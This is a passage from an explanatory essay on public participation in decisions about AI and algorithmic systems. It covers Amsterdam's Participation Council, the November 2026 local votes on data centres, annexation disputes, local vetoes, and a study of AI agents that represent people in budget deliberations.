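Modify overtakes Deploy on the average scores, Deploy loses its majority, and C's payment rises, even though everyone's wellbeing and opinions are the same across the columns. Group C would therefore gain by registering as two organisations, and A and B would lose if the city treated them as one group.

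Merging groups can also hide the people who lose. If the city combined B and C into one group of "applicants", their average wellbeing would rise from 4.25 under Drop to 5.08 under Deploy. A report with one row for residents and one for applicants would show both groups gaining. Officials can guard against this by repeating the analysis with different groupings and reporting the largest losses within each group.

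Even a well-defined group needs someone to speak for it, and that person may misjudge what the members want. In 2018 David Broockman and Christopher Skovron reported that American politicians in both parties thought their constituents were considerably more conservative than they were. The politicians made this mistake even though having to win elections gave them a reason to learn what their constituents thought. The head of an advocacy group may have less contact with the people the group claims to represent.

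Random selection avoids relying on spokespeople, but it does not guarantee that members of every group will take part or speak. O'Flynn and Sood report that about three-quarters of the people invited to deliberative polls do not attend. Attendance ranged from about 4 per cent in an Argentine poll to nearly 92 per cent in a Chinese one. Participants usually know more than those who stay away, and the most knowledgeable participants talk far more than the others. Organisers who recruit by telephone often cannot reach homeless people or hospital patients, some of whom depend heavily on welfare offices.

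### Consultation without power

People can take part in a decision and still be unable to change it. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US government on citizen participation, described this problem by ranking forms of participation on a ladder of eight rungs. The lowest two are manipulation and "therapy", in which officials try to correct the participants' attitudes. Above them are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

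Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to stop the project, but at first the city did not follow this advice. The council was probably on the rung of placation, where citizens may advise but officials keep the right to decide.

Mona Sloane and colleagues applied a similar criticism to AI in 2020. They warned of "participation-washing", in which a company involves people to make a project look ethical but gives them no control over it. They also pointed out that much participation in AI is work, such as labelling data, often done for little pay or credit. In 2022 Abeba Birhane and colleagues added that organisers should not assume participants represent everyone else. One of their more hopeful examples was Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that collected recordings of the Māori language to build speech tools and kept control of the data.

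Studies of AI projects suggest that such control is rare. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects in 2023 and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. Most projects consulted people about limited features of a design and seldom let them decide its purpose or whether to build it. In 2025 Emma Kallina, Thomas Bohné and Jat Singh surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten. The main reasons for involving stakeholders were commercial, such as pleasing customers and complying with the law. Both studies relied partly on what developers said about their own work, so they may have missed the views of the people who were consulted.

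Some newer initiatives ask for no more than earlier ones did. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for community assemblies, wants community decisions about AI to be "informed by everyone who they affect". A city could satisfy that wording by listening to group C and then deploying the system anyway.

Consultation without a veto can still be useful. Amsterdam's developers removed questionable variables after talking to the council, and an official may learn of a harm that no dataset records. O'Flynn and Sood note that open hearings tend to attract organised interests, educated people and those with strong feelings, which is a good reason not to give the final say to whoever attends. But an organiser should be able to say beforehand which decisions the participants could change, because a meeting that can't change any may mainly serve the organiser.

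### The data centre votes of November 2026

American voters had much more power over data centres on 3 November 2026. They voted on 41 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, and took the side of limiting or opposing data centres in all but one (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*).

| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
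| Banned all data centres | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Banned some, such as large ones | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Paused development for six months | 3 | Maine |
| Added zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Refused rezoning, permission or terms for negotiation | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Opposed data centres in a non-binding vote | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio |
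| Rejected extra reviews of large projects | 1 | North Dakota |

Some restrictions apply only above a certain size. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five outright bans in Ohio instead of three, probably because Bonatesta counts bans with narrow exceptions as partial.

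Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77 per cent of voters across the contests opposed data centre development, and that citizens had initiated more than half of the measures. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 per cent voted against in an advisory referendum, according to Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*. Nine of the measures could neither ban construction nor halt all planned facilities, so Mahoney overstates the legal effect in writing that voters everywhere except North Dakota did one or the other.

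Opponents worried about water, electricity bills, noise, air pollution and the loss of farmland. Some also saw an old injustice in the choice of sites. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in Florida, told Mahoney that companies were choosing marginalised and mainly Black communities. Supporters pointed to jobs, investment and property taxes. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, reports that members of building unions often defended projects at council meetings, and that President Trump considers data centres critical to winning the AI race against China.

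The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 819 people. Its measure would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large development. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) explains that the measure would not have affected the data centre already under construction there. Mayor Blake Hankey said it also covered other businesses and would have been a financial burden on a small city. The result is therefore weak evidence that Harwood's residents welcomed the data centre.

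Harwood also shows why a campaign group's claim to speak for residents needs checking. A group called Voices of Harwood proposed the measure because residents had felt "blindsided" when the city approved the data centre a month after making it public, but three-quarters of the voters rejected it. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reports the members' explanation that the ballot summary made the measure sound more burdensome than it was, and that a business group had helped to pay for mailers against it. In Ashville, Ohio, voters disagreed with their officials instead, rejecting the terms that the village had adopted for its talks with a data centre company.

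Party leaders did not speak for their voters either. Trump supports the industry, but *Trump’s AI push collides with data center backlash* (Long, 2026) found that 13 of the 20 communities voting on a ban or pause were in Republican-led districts.

### Neighbours without a vote

Local votes leave out people who live outside the boundary. In Sand Springs, Oklahoma, where the decision belonged to the city council, not the voters, the city annexed county land for an 827-acre data centre. Residents just outside the city told Tulsa Flyer (2026) that they learned of this about five months later. One of them, Candace Slaten, teaches at a city school and lives 200 feet from the site, but cannot vote in city elections. The mayor replied that the county represents these residents. A county commissioner said the county had no say either, except on possible tax agreements.

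A city can also use annexation to change who decides. Trenton, Ohio, wanted to annex about 600 acres from two neighbouring townships. The surrounding county had just paused new data centres in areas under its zoning control. WCPO's *As Trenton pursues 600-acre annexation, neighboring residents worry about future data center* explains that the pause would no longer have applied to the annexed land. City officials argued that annexation would let them require any data centre to use public water and sewers. The neighbours had no vote in Trenton, but their township trustees could obstruct the plan. WYSU's *Madison, St. Clair townships reject Trenton's effort to annex land* (2026) reports that both townships rejected the petition in August.

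The borough council of Spring City, Pennsylvania, firmly opposed a data centre that only the neighbouring township could approve or reject, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Many people who stood to gain from data centres had no vote either. They included construction workers who lived elsewhere and users of the AI systems the data centres would run. Residents of other towns may also have been affected, because a developer that one town turns away may build in another.

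### When local vetoes block wider benefits

The main argument against giving each town a veto is that every town may have good reasons to refuse a data centre, but if they all refuse, nobody gets the benefits. The same would be true of power lines or hospitals for infectious diseases. Communities had adopted roughly 400 moratoriums and bans before the November votes, according to Long. Vetoes may also push projects towards places whose residents are too poor or badly organised to refuse, which would worsen the injustice Davis described.

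A wider electorate would not necessarily be friendlier to data centres. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones. New York's governor ordered a one-year ban on large data centres. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide pause, although MultiState reports that she considered a moratorium "appropriate" in principle. These opinions make it hard to argue that a few selfish towns are frustrating everyone else's wishes. They do not show that data centres do more harm than good, since people may overlook benefits that are small for each user.

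Local governments also have less power than the word "veto" suggests. In Michigan, town leaders say they cannot stop data centres from moving in, and residents have struggled to get recall votes against officials onto the ballot, Figueroa Nogueira (2026) reports in *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights*. Saline Township wanted to refuse a 250-acre project, but the developer sued, and so did some residents, including people who wanted to sell their land. The township could not risk losing in court, and Tom's Hardware reports that it settled in return for concessions such as limits on water use.

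As a compromise, a state could decide how much capacity it needs and set minimum protections, while towns compete or bargain to host it. Trump moved slightly in this direction in October by suggesting that developers pay communities a "dividend". Payments to a town would still miss people just outside its limits, such as the neighbours of Sand Springs, unless the state defined the affected area by noise, water and electricity use.

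### AI agents as stand-ins

Another proposal is to let AI agents speak for people who lack the time, knowledge or opportunity to speak for themselves. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) tested this. Each agent first interviews the person it will represent, then joins a discussion with other people's agents. Each agent sends one message per round, while a separate "Policy Writer" agent revises a draft.

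Anthis and colleagues began with simulated people. In 1,000 discussions about governing swarms of AI agents, the simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers therefore switched to a task with unavoidable conflict, dividing a budget among four priorities. They measured how closely the group's budget matched the one that each simulated person wanted:

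similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

For example, if someone wants to divide the money among four priorities as 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chooses 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80.

Across 5,947 discussions, people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Of the five underlying models, Claude-Opus-5 was the most influential and Mistral-Large the least. Telling an agent to rely more on logic and less on personal stories made no clear difference. So a wealthy developer with a better model and a stubborn agent might get more of what it wanted than a welfare applicant with the default settings, even if the developer's arguments were no better.

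The researchers then asked 746 Americans to try three ways of setting a budget and rate their satisfaction with each from 1 to 10:

| Process | What the participant did | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview, then let an agent debate | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

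Participants considered the agents about as fair as speaking for themselves. Anthis and colleagues say that the agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That is the figure for one of three satisfaction measures, and the figures for the other two are about 58 and 40 per cent. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare the agents with a discussion among humans, which none of them had tried.

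Most participants said that their agents had represented them accurately, but one felt that theirs had been "steamrolled". Those with less cooperative agents were keener on the process. This gives everyone a reason to choose a stubborn agent, but if everyone did, nobody would gain an advantage and the discussion might get worse. Eighty per cent of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate the system.

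The study offers little support for using agents to represent people who are absent. Its human participants all gave interviews and could say afterwards whether their agents had got them wrong. A future applicant can't do either, and a data worker in Nairobi could do so only if somebody asked them. Without interviews, an agent would have to guess their views from general information about people like them, and the simulated people in the study were not meant to predict what real people would think. If a stand-in for group C were as easily satisfied as the simulated people were in the first experiment, it might approve Deploy almost at once.

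People can change their minds after even a good interview. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points when agents represented them, and by 15.4 when they took part directly. An agent that keeps arguing for the original budget may be defending a position the person has given up.

Agents also raise a problem of accountability, because the organiser chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides which absent people get an agent. Those people cannot dismiss their agent. A city could then announce that future applicants had agreed to a system when it had only consulted software it set up itself. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend human participation, not replace it. For instance, a city could ask an agent to list objections that data workers might raise, then take the list to a union that represents them.

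Absent people can also have a human representative. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations. The commissioner has to guess what future people will want, as an AI agent would, but must defend those guesses in public. Like the Participation Council, the commissioner cannot block a decision.
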